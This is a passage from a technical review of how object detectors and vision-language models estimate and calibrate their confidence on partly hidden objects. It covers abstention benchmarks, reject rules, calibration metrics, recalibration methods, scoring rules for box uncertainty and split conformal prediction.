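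When Carter and colleagues kept the best 5% of each CIFAR-10 image, the networks were as accurate as on whole images and 1 to 4 percentage points more confident. Four people who tried to classify images reduced this way got 19% right, compared with about 94% for whole images.

A search chose which 5% of the pixels to keep, whereas a parked van hides whatever is behind it, so these results don't show that a car can be 95% hidden without any loss of confidence. With a random 5% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance. New networks trained only on the selected pixels reached nearly full accuracy, so those pixels do carry real information. The high confidence was therefore mostly justified on this dataset, but it relied on patterns that may not hold elsewhere. An ensemble might expose this reliance, because one network classified images reduced to its own selected pixels with 95%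 accuracy, while a second network of the same design reached only 26% on the same images.

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) found that for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the highest confidence that any region of a given size could produce rose steadily with the size of the region. This doesn't contradict the results on remnants, because the test went only up to the area that restored the original confidence. Confidence can fall as the visible region shrinks and still be far too high. It may not fall smoothly either. *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix, 2019) found many cases where one row or column of pixels made the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

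Newer models can also be confident without using the relevant pixels. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) tests three vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. It shows six examples that all three models got wrong with a confidence above 0.99. Removing the relevant region hardly changed the result. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

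The same operation can be used to check whether a claim depends on the object itself. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) computes the average log-probability of a claim's words given the image, then blacks out the object, recomputes the value and subtracts it from the first. If the probability of "pedestrian" drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the difference is 2.2. If it drops only to 0.85, the difference is 0.06, and the claim depends on the surroundings or the base rate. This check would distinguish the walking legs from the unseen person behind the van, which the softmax score could not do.

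### Partly hidden objects

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, used real occlusion. They cut animals and other objects in 23 classes out of video frames, excluded blurred and very small ones from the test, and compared classifiers with 18 people. The table shows the percentage each named correctly:

| | Not hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
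|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 |
| Swin transformer, best version | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 69.6 | 58.7 |
| VGG-16 | 75.5 | 67.4 | 55.4 |

From the first column to the last, accuracy fell by 15 points for people and 17 for the best network. If people do about as well as the best possible classifier would, much of the network's loss may be unavoidable. To stay calibrated, the network would have to lower its average confidence by 17 points too.

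Kassaw and colleagues trained their classifiers only on unobstructed objects. Training on occluded ones may help, but *OASIC* (2026) found that no single model was best at every level of occlusion. Its method marks the pixels that probably belong to an occluder, paints them grey, estimates how much of the object is hidden and picks a classifier tuned for that level. This raised a summary measure of accuracy across occlusion levels by 18.5 points over training directly on occluded images. A system could also use the estimate of how much is hidden, which softmax does not provide, to decide when not to name an object.

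### Models that can answer "cannot determine"

A vision-language model has no fixed list of classes, so it can answer that it can't identify an object. Recognizing that something is hidden would help it do this well. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, tested 22 such models on 4,588 questions about images in which software had added a possible occluder. Many models did about as well as chance when asked whether a named object was partly hidden. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 77% of the time, and three volunteers averaged 97%. The models averaged 27% when asked to choose from four options how much was hidden, and when the open-source models were wrong, they mostly guessed too low. Their accuracy in picking the right description of the whole object fell from 57% when less than a fifth was hidden to 37% when at least two fifths were.

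Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, tested whether models decline to answer when they should. They placed furniture in front of objects in simulated rooms and asked about the objects' position, depth and size. When less than 5% of an object was visible, the correct answer was "cannot determine". The questions didn't require models to name the object, but a classifier looking at a mostly hidden object lacks the same kind of evidence.

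| Model | Correct when the image settles the answer (%) | Correctly declined when it doesn't (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.3 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2 | 8.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.9 | 8.3 |
| Random choice | 32.3 | 23.3 |

GPT-4o declined to answer more often than the other seven models, but it was also the least accurate on answerable questions. The models did well when asked directly whether an object was visible, but they often answered questions about its position even when it wasn't. Prompting GPT-5-mini to check visibility first raised its rate of correct refusals from 8% to 30% but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66% to 55%. Fine-tuning a small model on such cases improved both its rate of correct refusals and its accuracy on answerable questions.

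A network may contain information about whether a question can be answered even when its output doesn't reflect it. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses pairs of physics videos in which one change, such as hiding the decisive moment, makes the outcome impossible to determine. The 16 models tested seldom declined to answer on their own, yet a simple classifier using a model's internal values could separate answerable from unanswerable videos with an AUROC of up to 0.91. Shifting those values along one direction in a single layer made a model decline more or less often. If detectors are similar, an extra output trained on their internal features might indicate when too little of an object is visible to name it, though no one has shown this for half-hidden pedestrians.

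Hidden objects can sometimes be inferred from visible ones. In Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' *CAPTURe* (2025), a black box covers part of a regular pattern, such as a grid of cups, and the task is to count all the objects, including those behind the box. A model that declined to answer whenever something was covered would fail this test. People made an average error of 3.8% on photographs. Four vision-language models averaged 21.1% without the box and 27.4% with it, so most of their error came from poor counting, not occlusion. A program that counted only the visible objects beat all four. For one photograph of 19 bottle caps, GPT-4o reported 18 visible and 5 hidden.

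A model given no image should always decline to answer, but *MIRAGE* (Asadi, 2026) reports that leading models readily describe images they were never given. Training can reduce this. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) paired each training question with its proper image, a blank one and two wrong ones, and taught the models to answer only for the proper image. The share of unfounded answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, though the models also refused to answer for some valid images. The remaining failures were on wrong images of the same kind as the proper one, which resembles the robot's confusion of one soup can with another.

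The wording of the option to decline can also matter. In images with simulated fog, *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) found that models refused more often as their accuracy fell when the option gave the reason for declining, but one model was slow to decline when the option was a plain "I don't know". The models were small, and fog dims an object evenly, whereas occlusion hides part of it.

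### When people disagree

Training labels usually contain one class per object, even if annotators disagreed about it. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) separates such ambiguity from label noise. A noisy label is wrong even though the image shows the right class, whereas an ambiguous image doesn't show which class is right. Ambiguity can come from occlusion or from different readings of the labelling instructions. Kassaw and colleagues measured 80% human accuracy on objects more than half hidden, which implies that two people picked at random would agree at least 64% of the time.

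Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected about 51 labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives more than 80% of these images an uncertainty score below 0.1, so most were clear even at this low resolution. But suppose 60% of people call a certain kind of image a pedestrian and 40% a rider. The majority label is always "pedestrian", so a network trained on it learns to give "pedestrian" a probability of nearly 100%. If the network is trained on the full spread of labels instead, its loss is lowest when it gives "pedestrian" a probability of 60%.

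Networks that Peterson and colleagues trained on the spread of people's labels for each image were far less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less typical ones. The images were low-resolution, not occluded, so a benefit for hidden objects is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

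Votes can also mislead, just as shared guesses about hidden feet can. If every annotator assumes that a person behind a van is a pedestrian, the vote is unanimous. The driving dataset in *MUSES* (Brödermann, 2024) partly avoids this problem. Annotators label each image, then revise the labels using other frames and a recording of the same place in normal conditions. Pixels whose class changes or stays unknown are marked "difficult", which shows where the first view was not enough. Annotation took 4.6 hours per image.

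An easier way is to lower the training target by rule. *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) crops training images at random and reduces the target for the correct class as more of the image disappears. The target falls slowly at first and then faster, as human accuracy does when less of an object is visible. This improved calibration and accuracy under occlusion. However, the rule depends only on area, so a visible head and an equal area of dark trousers get the same target, although the head is much better evidence of a person.

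### The reject option

Once a classifier has usable probabilities, it needs a rule for when to withhold a label. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label, c for a withheld label and 0 for a correct label. If the most probable class has probability p, naming it carries an average penalty of 1 − p. Withholding the label carries a smaller penalty when c is less than 1 − p, so the classifier should withhold it when p is below 1 − c, which is known as Chow's rule.

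If withholding a label has a loss of c = 0.2 and a wrong label has a loss of 1, the system should name an object only when its top class has a probability above 0.8. If a detection has a 70% probability of being a pedestrian, the expected loss is 0.3 with the label and 0.2 without it, so the system should withhold the label. At 90%, the expected loss of naming it falls to 0.1, so the system should name it. Suppose 60 of 100 detections have a probability of 0.95 and the other 40 have 0.7. The total expected loss is 3 + 12 = 15 if the system names all of them, 20 if it rejects all of them, and 3 + 8 = 11 if it follows the rule. The rule treats all errors as equally serious, but in real driving decisions they aren't.

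Selective classification leaves out the cost and measures the selective risk, the error rate among the cases the classifier answers, at a given acceptance rate. The acceptance rate is the share of all cases it answers. (Researchers call this share "coverage", which means something else for prediction sets.) In the example, the selective risk is 15% at an acceptance rate of 100% and 5% at 60%. Plotting risk against acceptance rate for every cut-off shows how well the confidence scores rank errors below correct answers.

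The average can hide what happens to occluded objects. Suppose a detector produces 960 detections of visible objects and 40 of hidden ones, with a score of either 0.95 or 0.6:

| | Score 0.95 | Score 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible objects | 873 of 900 correct | 36 of 60 correct |
| Hidden objects | 10 of 20 correct | 14 of 20 correct |

In an invented example, rejecting all predictions with confidence below 0.8 lowers the overall error rate from 6.7% to 4.0% but raises the error rate for hidden objects from 40% to 50%. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that this effect occurs in practice. It also found that rejection can work well when a model is equally accurate for all groups before anything is rejected, which is clearly not the case for visible and hidden objects.

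### Falling back to a broader class

When a classifier's confidence in "pedestrian" is too low, it may still be able to report a useful broader class. *Confident AI* (2022) arranges the classes in a tree and adds up the probabilities under each branch. Suppose the output is 50% pedestrian, 25% rider, 15% car and 10% traffic sign, and the system requires at least 80% to report a class. "Pedestrian" and "person" (75%) fall short, so the system reports "road user" (90%). *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) also moves up to broader classes in this way and reports that doing so consistently improved calibration.

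The sum is reliable only if every class probability is calibrated, not just the highest. The probabilities must also add up to 1, but a detector that scores classes independently might give 0.7 to "pedestrian" and 0.6 to "rider", for a total of 1.3.

The classifier climbs to a more general class only if the specific class scores too low. The unseen person behind the van would keep the label "pedestrian" because the base rate alone gives it 90%. At the top of the tree, the probabilities always sum to 1, whether or not the image shows anything, so reaching the top means "unclassifiable" without giving the reason.

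### Where the probabilities are least checked

Chow's rule needs to know only on which side of the limit a probability falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With c = 0.2, the limit is 0.8, so the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice, but that objection is too strong by itself.

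Errors matter when they move a score across the limit. In the table above, the classifier correctly named only half of the 20 hidden objects with a score of 0.95. Naming them gives a total loss of 10, while rejecting them would give a loss of 4. A calibration check on all 920 detections with that score would not reveal the problem, because 96% of them were correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when probability estimates are badly off and proposed separate limits for different classes. Limits could similarly be set for different degrees of occlusion, but the system would need an estimate of how much of each object is hidden and enough labelled examples at each degree to set the limit.

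Test examples of the most heavily hidden people are scarce because the usual test subsets stop at 80% hidden. In EuroCity Persons, Braun and colleagues used ignore regions for indistinct groups and for anyone whose class was in doubt, so the dataset can't be used to check whether a score of 0.9 for such a person was justified.

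## How are uncertainty estimates checked against the truth?

Evaluators check confidence scores by comparing them with how often the detector was correct across many detections. A single detection, such as a half-hidden pedestrian scored at 0.9, is either right or wrong, so it is not enough to check the score. For box variance, evaluators compare the predicted spread with the actual errors. A detector can do well on both checks and still be badly wrong about hidden objects.

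### Calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) began as a measure for classifiers. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) · |average scoreⱼ − share correctⱼ|

Here nⱼ is the number of predictions in bin j and n is the total. If 200 of 1,000 predictions fall in a bin with an average score of 0.75, and 60% of them are correct, that bin adds 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03.

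The version for detectors, D-ECE, counts a detection as correct if it matches an annotation, so the share of correct detections is the precision. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) also bins detections by the position and size of the box, so that errors in one part of the image can't cancel errors in another. With five bins each for the score, two coordinates, width and height, there are 3,125 cells, and filling them takes a lot of test data.

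D-ECE does not measure how well a correct box fits the object. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) criticizes this and proposes localization-aware ECE (LaECE), which compares the score with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct detections. Suppose 100 detections score 0.8, and 80 of them are correct with an average IoU of 0.75. The gap is zero for D-ECE but 0.8 − (0.8 × 0.75) = 0.2 for LaECE.

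In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) went further and dropped the IoU threshold. In their version, LaECE₀, the score should equal the IoU with the matched object, or zero if there is none. In one of their examples, a car is detected with an IoU of 0.48, so the target score is 0 under LaECE with the usual threshold and 0.48 under LaECE₀. This suits hidden objects, whose boxes can easily fall just short of an IoU of 0.5, but it again combines uncertainty about whether an object is present with uncertainty about its extent. A score of 0.5 could mean that a person is certainly there but the box has an expected IoU of only 0.5, or that the box fits perfectly half the time and contains nobody the other half.

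A low calibration error doesn't make scores informative either. If a detector gives every detection a score of 0.7 and 70% of them are correct, its D-ECE is zero, but the scores don't distinguish correct detections from incorrect ones.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose a detector gives 1,000 detections a score of 0.8. Of these, 900 are of clearly visible objects, and 85% are correct. The other 100 are of occluded objects, and 35% are correct. That makes 765 + 35 = 800 correct detections, or 80%, so the calibration error is zero. Yet the score is 5 points too low for visible objects and 45 points too high for occluded ones.

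Even when detections are split into two groups before averaging, the average can hide poor calibration on occluded objects. The weighted average of the two gaps is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.09, which could be mistaken for the result of a moderately well calibrated detector. The gap of 0.45 is visible only in a separate figure for occluded objects, so evaluators have to report calibration for each occlusion level. They also need to report the number of detections behind each figure. A measured 35% has a margin of error of about ±9 points with 100 detections and about ±21 points with 20.

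False positives are hard to group by occlusion because they match no object and so have no annotated occlusion grade. Leaving them out would make every group look more accurate than it is. The evaluator could instead group detections by something measurable for all of them, such as how much of each box a nearer detection covers. A car could also compute this on the road, where it has no annotations.

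Similar differences already appear when researchers group objects by size. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) describes a confidence bias that depends on box size. *Beyond Classification* (2023) compares two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, that have the same average precision on medium-sized objects. FCOS is better calibrated on those objects, but the two have similar calibration errors on small ones.

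### Which detections count

Calibration error also depends on the score cut-off. Researchers usually measure D-ECE on detections that score above 0.3 and average precision on the 100 highest-scoring detections in each image, so the two figures describe different sets of detections. Kuzucu and colleagues varied the cut-off on COCO. Cal-DETR, a transformer trained with an extra loss for calibration, had the lowest D-ECE of the compared methods at 0.3 but not at the other cut-offs. Of five standard detectors, RS R-CNN had the highest D-ECE at 0.3 and the lowest at 0.7.

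Raising the confidence cut-off can lower the calibration error just by removing detections. When Park and colleagues varied the cut-off from 0 to 1 for four transformers, D-ECE was lowest close to 1, where only a few confident and correct detections remain. Missed objects have no score, so they add nothing to the error. Average precision has the opposite bias and is highest with a cut-off near 0.

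To choose a sensible cut-off, Kuzucu and colleagues use the localization-recall-precision error (LRP):

LRP = (false positives + missed objects + sum of location errors) / (false positives + missed objects + correct detections)

Each correct detection has a location error between 0 and 1. A low confidence cut-off produces more false positives and a high one misses more objects, so the best value lies in between. With cut-offs chosen this way, Co-DETR, which had the lowest LaECE₀ of the 14 detectors tested, found 77.3% of the objects in COCO with a precision of 89.9%. Its calibration figures don't cover the other 22.7%, which probably include a disproportionate number of hidden objects.

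### Repairing scores after training

Engineers can often correct a detector's scores without retraining it, using labelled images held back from training. Temperature scaling turns a score p back into a raw number, log(p / (1 − p)), divides it by a constant T and applies the sigmoid function again. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.8 becomes 0.67. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any T. Platt scaling can change that score too, because it adds a second constant to the raw number.

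Isotonic regression maps old scores to new ones with a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls. Suppose equal numbers of detections score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and 50%, 40% and 70% of them are correct. The curve can't fall between 0.6 and 0.7, so it gives both groups a new score of 0.45, and it changes 0.8 to 0.7.

Kuzucu and colleagues compared these repairs with Cal-DETR, starting from Deformable DETR. The errors are in percentage points, for detections on COCO that scored above 0.3:

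| Method | D-ECE | LaECE |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified detector | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 | 12.9 |
| Platt scaling, fitted for D-ECE | 0.9 | 16.3 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for D-ECE | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for LaECE | 10.2 | 8.9 |

The simple repairs did much better than the special training, but only on the measure they were fitted for. Both repairs fitted for D-ECE made LaECE worse than it was without repair. A claim that a detector is "calibrated" therefore needs to include the definition of a correct detection.

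The held-back images must also resemble the test images. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on a different dataset, D-ECE rose to 14.2. Earlier studies had fitted their repairs this way, which made special training look better than it was. Some of those studies had also undertrained the ordinary detector on Cityscapes, a set of street images. With longer training and larger images, that detector reached a D-ECE of 2.9, compared with 4.0 for Cal-DETR.

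Temperature scaling was the weakest recalibration method. On Cityscapes, the calibration error (LaECE₀) was 20.3 before recalibration, 20.9 after temperature scaling in its usual form, and 9.0 after isotonic regression with a separate curve for each class. Isotonic regression also reduced the error when the test images had artificial fog, from 18.5 to 10.0. But a curve fitted on COCO slightly raised the error on photographs from another collection, from 16.4 to 17.2.

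A correction curve should be fitted to the detector's final probabilities, after post-processing. According to *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022), Faster R-CNN's class probabilities are too low before post-processing and too high after it. A curve fitted to the raw probabilities would therefore raise the final ones, which need to be lowered.

None of these methods would help with the 1,000 detections that all scored 0.8. Each method gives detections with equal scores the same new score, and because 80% of these detections are correct, that score would again be 0.8. The system needs an estimate of occlusion as a second input. It could then use separate curves for visible and occluded objects, giving them scores of 0.85 and 0.35 respectively. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* similarly uses position and size as extra inputs.

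Predicted box variances can need recalibration too. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues found that 99% of the true values fell within one standard deviation of EfficientDet's prediction, when about 68% should. The predicted variances were too large overall, though they could still have been too small for hidden objects. Isotonic regression, fitted separately for each coordinate and class and scaled to object size, cut the calibration error of the variances from 0.384 to 0.025 on KITTI and from 0.323 to 0.017 on BDD100K.

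On BDD100K, however, the same repair raised the negative log-likelihood from 3.69 to 4.23 (lower is better). The most likely reason is that it narrowed the spread for most boxes, which suited the typical box but left the spread far too small for some badly misplaced ones. If those are mostly boxes on hidden objects, the repair made the estimates worse where they matter most. A single scaling factor chosen to minimize the negative log-likelihood lowered it to 3.46 but left a calibration error of 0.217.

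### Scoring rules for boxes

A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty once the true value is known. The rule is proper if no prediction has a lower average penalty than the true distribution. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is proper. It is the loss that trains a detector to predict variance, computed on test images. The energy score is also proper:

ES = E‖X − z‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here z is the true box, and X and X′ are boxes drawn independently from the predicted distribution. The first term is the average distance from the drawn boxes to the true one. The second term rewards spread, because the first alone would favour a detector that predicted no uncertainty. Unlike NLL, which depends only on the predicted density at the true value, the energy score also rewards boxes that are close to the true one.

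For a single box edge that is 20 pixels off, the two rules give these penalties, leaving out a constant in the NLL:

| Stated standard deviation | NLL | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 9.61 | 17.2 |
| 20 pixels | 3.50 | 12.0 |
| 80 pixels | 4.41 | 20.7 |

NLL penalizes understating the spread more than overstating it, and the energy score does the reverse. A detector can therefore keep its NLL tolerable by predicting a large spread for every box. If it predicts no spread at all, its energy score is only the error itself, 20 pixels in this case, whereas its NLL would be infinite.

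In *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, Harakeh and Waslander (2021) found both problems in practice. They added predicted box distributions to DETR, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN and trained each with NLL, with the energy score and with a third loss that isn't a proper scoring rule. DETR trained with NLL predicted a large spread whether or not the box was accurate. Training it with the energy score instead lowered the calibration error of its boxes from 0.051 to 0.007 and raised average precision from 37.1% to 40.0%. RetinaNet's calibration error fell from 0.024 to 0.006, while Faster R-CNN's hardly changed. Detectors trained with the improper loss predicted the smallest spreads. Their energy scores were about as good as those of detectors trained on the energy score, but their NLL was much worse. Harakeh and Waslander therefore recommend reporting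 both NLL and the energy score.

Harakeh and Waslander also scored correct detections separately from misplaced boxes, those with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. For the misplaced boxes, the large spreads of the NLL-trained DETR were slightly better estimates than the small ones. They still prefer to train with the energy score, because correct detections outnumber misplaced boxes by at least two to one. This argument is weak for occlusion, since a box that stops at a car's roof counts as misplaced.

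Their results for RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN are a bigger problem for hidden objects. As boxes got worse, the predicted spread rose until the IoU dropped to about 0.5, then fell for still worse boxes. Harakeh and Waslander suspect the cause is the training procedure, which computes the box loss mostly on candidates with an IoU between 0.5 and 0.9. If so, a box that covers only a fifth of the full person could have a small predicted spread. DETR, which also trains on poor boxes, didn't have this problem.

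### Probability-based detection quality

Hall and colleagues proposed probability-based detection quality (PDQ) in 2020 to judge class, box and missed objects with one number:

PDQ = Σ √(Q_S · Q_L) / (number of objects + number of false positives)

The sum runs over detections matched to an object. The spatial quality Q_S is high when the predicted box distribution covers the object and leaves out the background. The label quality Q_L is the probability the detector gives to the true class. Suppose an image shows three people. The detector finds two of them, each with a Q_S of 0.64 and a Q_L of 1, misses the third and reports one false positive. The PDQ is (0.8 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.4. The missed person lowers the PDQ but would not affect D-ECE or the scoring rules for boxes.

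PDQ is not proper, however, and contestants in a 2019 detection challenge exploited this. They raised their PDQ by replacing their class probabilities with 1 for the top class and 0 for the rest. If the top class is right 90% of the time and the box is perfect, reporting 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.9 × √0.9 + 0.1 × √0.1 = 0.885 on average, while reporting 1 and 0 scores 0.9. For a hidden person who is a pedestrian with 60% probability and a rider with 40%, reporting those probabilities scores 0.72 on average, while reporting 1 and 0 scores only 0.6. The trick presumably raised overall scores because most objects detected in the challenge were fairly clear, but it discards the information that a controller needs about hidden ones.

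The spatial part of PDQ has its own bias towards boxes that are too small, which is the wrong bias when a person's legs are hidden. Harakeh and Waslander scored three predictions with the same stated spread. A box 15 pixels too small on every side had a spatial quality of 51.9%, compared with 46.0% for one 15 pixels too large. A box 14 pixels too large also scored lower than the small one, at 50.0%, although its error was smaller and both NLL and the energy score ranked it first. But Harakeh and Waslander's own evaluation leaves out missed objects, so replacing PDQ with it would lose a useful check on them.

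### Calibration per object

Park and colleagues' object-level calibration error (OCE) scores each annotated object instead of each detection. For each object, it averages the class probabilities of all detections whose IoU with the object reaches a set threshold. It then computes the Brier score of that average, which is the sum over classes of the squared difference between the probability and the truth (1 for the right class, 0 for the others). An object with no such detection gets a Brier score of 1. OCE is the average of these scores over all objects, calculated with IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75.

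Suppose one detection assigns a pedestrian probabilities of 0.8 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "rider". The Brier score is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. If a high cut-off removes the detection, the score rises to 1. If a low cut-off also keeps a suppressed duplicate with zero for both classes, the average probabilities drop to 0.4 and 0.05, and the score rises to 0.36. OCE is therefore lowest at a moderate cut-off, which was typically around 0.3 in the reported tests and about 0.5 for one transformer, UP-DETR.

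OCE has gaps too. It leaves out false positives that overlap no object, so phantom pedestrians on an empty road don't raise the error. In a crowd, one detection can also count for two people. In the NMS example, where two pedestrians are 12 pixels apart, the front person's box has an IoU of 0.54 with the person behind. At an IoU limit of 0.5, a front box scored 0.9 gives the person behind a Brier score of about 0.01, even if the detector missed that person. At 0.75, the front box no longer matches the person behind and the miss counts in full, so evaluators of crowded scenes should report results at the two limits separately.

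Park and colleagues also worked out which scores the training loss of a detection transformer rewards when it is unclear which query will be paired with an object. If a query is the match with probability P, the best score for it is

P / (P + w(1 − P))

where w is the weight of errors on background, for example 0.1. For P = 0.5, the formula gives 0.91. If two queries compete equally for a half-hidden person, training pushes both towards 0.91, although each is the match only half the time. Park and colleagues expect this kind of competition among overlapping objects that look alike, but their evidence for it is a set of example images.

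They also estimate how far to trust the detections in a whole image. Their measure is the average score of the retained predictions minus a constant times the average score of the discarded ones. Discarded predictions tend to score slightly higher when the transformer's predictions are less certain, so a small difference suggests less reliable detections. For four transformers trained on COCO, the measure's correlation with average precision on the same image was 0.59 to 0.66, compared with 0.46 to 0.54 for the average score of detections scoring above 0.3. The measure's correlation was 0.36 to 0.44 on Cityscapes and 0.28 to 0.35 with added fog. The measure could help select images for people to review, but these correlations are too weak to determine whether the transformer missed a particular pedestrian.

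### When the annotation is a guess

All these measures use the annotation as the truth, but annotators have to estimate the hidden part of a full-extent box. Suppose a detector's box on a half-hidden person has the right top and sides and is 55 pixels tall. If the annotator drew a box 100 pixels tall, the IoU is 0.55 and the detection counts as correct. If another annotator drew it 115 pixels tall, the IoU is 0.48, and the same detection counts as a false positive and the person as missed.

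The annotators' guesses also distort the check on box variance. Suppose a detector's errors in placing hidden feet have a standard deviation of 15 pixels, and the detector reports that figure correctly. If the annotators' errors are independent of the detector's and have a standard deviation of 10 pixels, the differences between the predicted and annotated positions have a standard deviation of √(15² + 10²) ≈ 18 pixels. The detector's one-standard-deviation range then contains 59% of the annotated positions instead of 68%, so an accurate estimate looks overconfident. If the detector has learned the annotators' rule of thumb, the differences shrink, and an estimate that is wrong about the real feet looks accurate.

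Very small objects cause similar trouble even when nothing hides them. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) studied people in infrared drone images. For a person 4 pixels wide and 12 tall, a box shifted two pixels sideways and one vertically has an IoU of only 0.30. Training a detector with a calibration loss that treated such boxes as wrong raised LaECE in all three groups of images, for example from 0.069 to 0.076 where people stood out least from the background.

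Zhang and Su replaced IoU in the loss with a similarity based on the distance between boxes, which gives the shifted box 0.87. With a threshold of 0.5, this measure accepts 84% of the detections that IoU rejects, not counting those with another person nearby. But it also accepts boxes that miss the person entirely. A box 10 pixels to the side of a person 4 pixels wide still gets 0.53, and in a crowd, a box that far off could be on someone else.

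Repeated annotation can show how large the guesses are, but the EuroCity Persons check left out hidden pedestrians. *Bayesian Detector Combination for Object Detection with Crowdsourced Annotations* (2024) describes a method that models each annotator's errors in box position and scale as Gaussians and estimates them while the detector trains. But the method matches annotations to the detector's predictions, so it would probably miss a bias that all the annotators share and the detector has learned.

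Campi, Tondo and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging*, trained a separate detector on each expert's annotations and combined the predictions. This gave better calibration than training on everyone's labels mixed together. The same approach could work for street scenes if several people labeled each hidden pedestrian. Their disagreement about where the hidden feet are would then become an estimate of the uncertainty in that position.

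Disagreement among annotators about an object's class also distorts calibration. When 60% of annotators see a pedestrian but the dataset keeps only the majority label, a detector that gives "pedestrian" 0.6 looks 40 points underconfident, and recalibrating it on those labels would push its score towards 1. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) recalibrated on the full spread of answers instead, which reduced the calibration error by 55% to 87% compared with temperature scaling. Using one annotator's answer per example worked just as well. A dataset may therefore not need dozens of votes per object, as long as it doesn't replace individual answers with the majority's. They tested image and text classification, partly with simulated annotators, but not bounding boxes.

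To check estimates of where an object's hidden parts are, the evaluator needs scenes in which the full outline is known. Simulators provide such scenes, and so do datasets with pasted-in occluders, such as VehicleOcclusion. On real streets, a second camera or an earlier frame can sometimes show the part that the test image hides. Using more annotators can measure how much they disagree, but it can't establish where a pedestrian's hidden feet are.

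## What can conformal prediction guarantee for hidden objects?

Conformal prediction uses annotated images to calculate a margin for each new box, so that the widened box contains the annotated one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any detector, even one whose uncertainty estimates are poor. However, the 90% is an average over all detected objects, so the guarantee can hold even when the margins fail for most hidden objects, as long as they work for nearly all visible ones.

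### Computing the margin

The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Hold back some annotated images that play no part in training.
2. For each object in them, measure how far each edge of the predicted box is from the annotated edge. The largest of the four errors is the object's score.
3. Sort the n scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error limit.
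4. Move every edge of each new box outwards by that score.

With 99 calibration boxes and an error limit of 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 14 pixels, every new box grows by 14 pixels on each side.

This works because of how the new object's unknown score ranks among all 100 scores, its own and the other 99. If the scores are equally likely to come in any order, the new one has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. When it is, no edge is off by more than 14 pixels, so the widened box contains the annotated one. If no two scores are equal, coverage also exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1). *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (Bao, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives this bound for a related method.

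The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage with a particular set can fall below the target. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, calculate that with a 90% target, coverage should be within about 2 percentage points of the target for 1,000 calibration objects and within half a point for 10,000. By the same formula, the standard deviation of coverage is about 3 points for 99 objects.

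A gripper needs a smaller box, made by moving each edge inwards by the margin. The remaining area lies inside the annotated box with the same 90% probability, and Timans and colleagues suggest using it as a grasping zone. A heavily hidden object may have no such area; a box 41 pixels wide, for example, disappears if each side moves in by 25 pixels.

### Objects from the same image

The argument above assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration scores and the new score are equally likely in any order. Objects from one image may violate this assumption because they share the lighting, the camera position and often the obstacle that hides them. If 99 calibration pedestrians come from five photographs of crowds, they may provide little more information than five independent pedestrians would.

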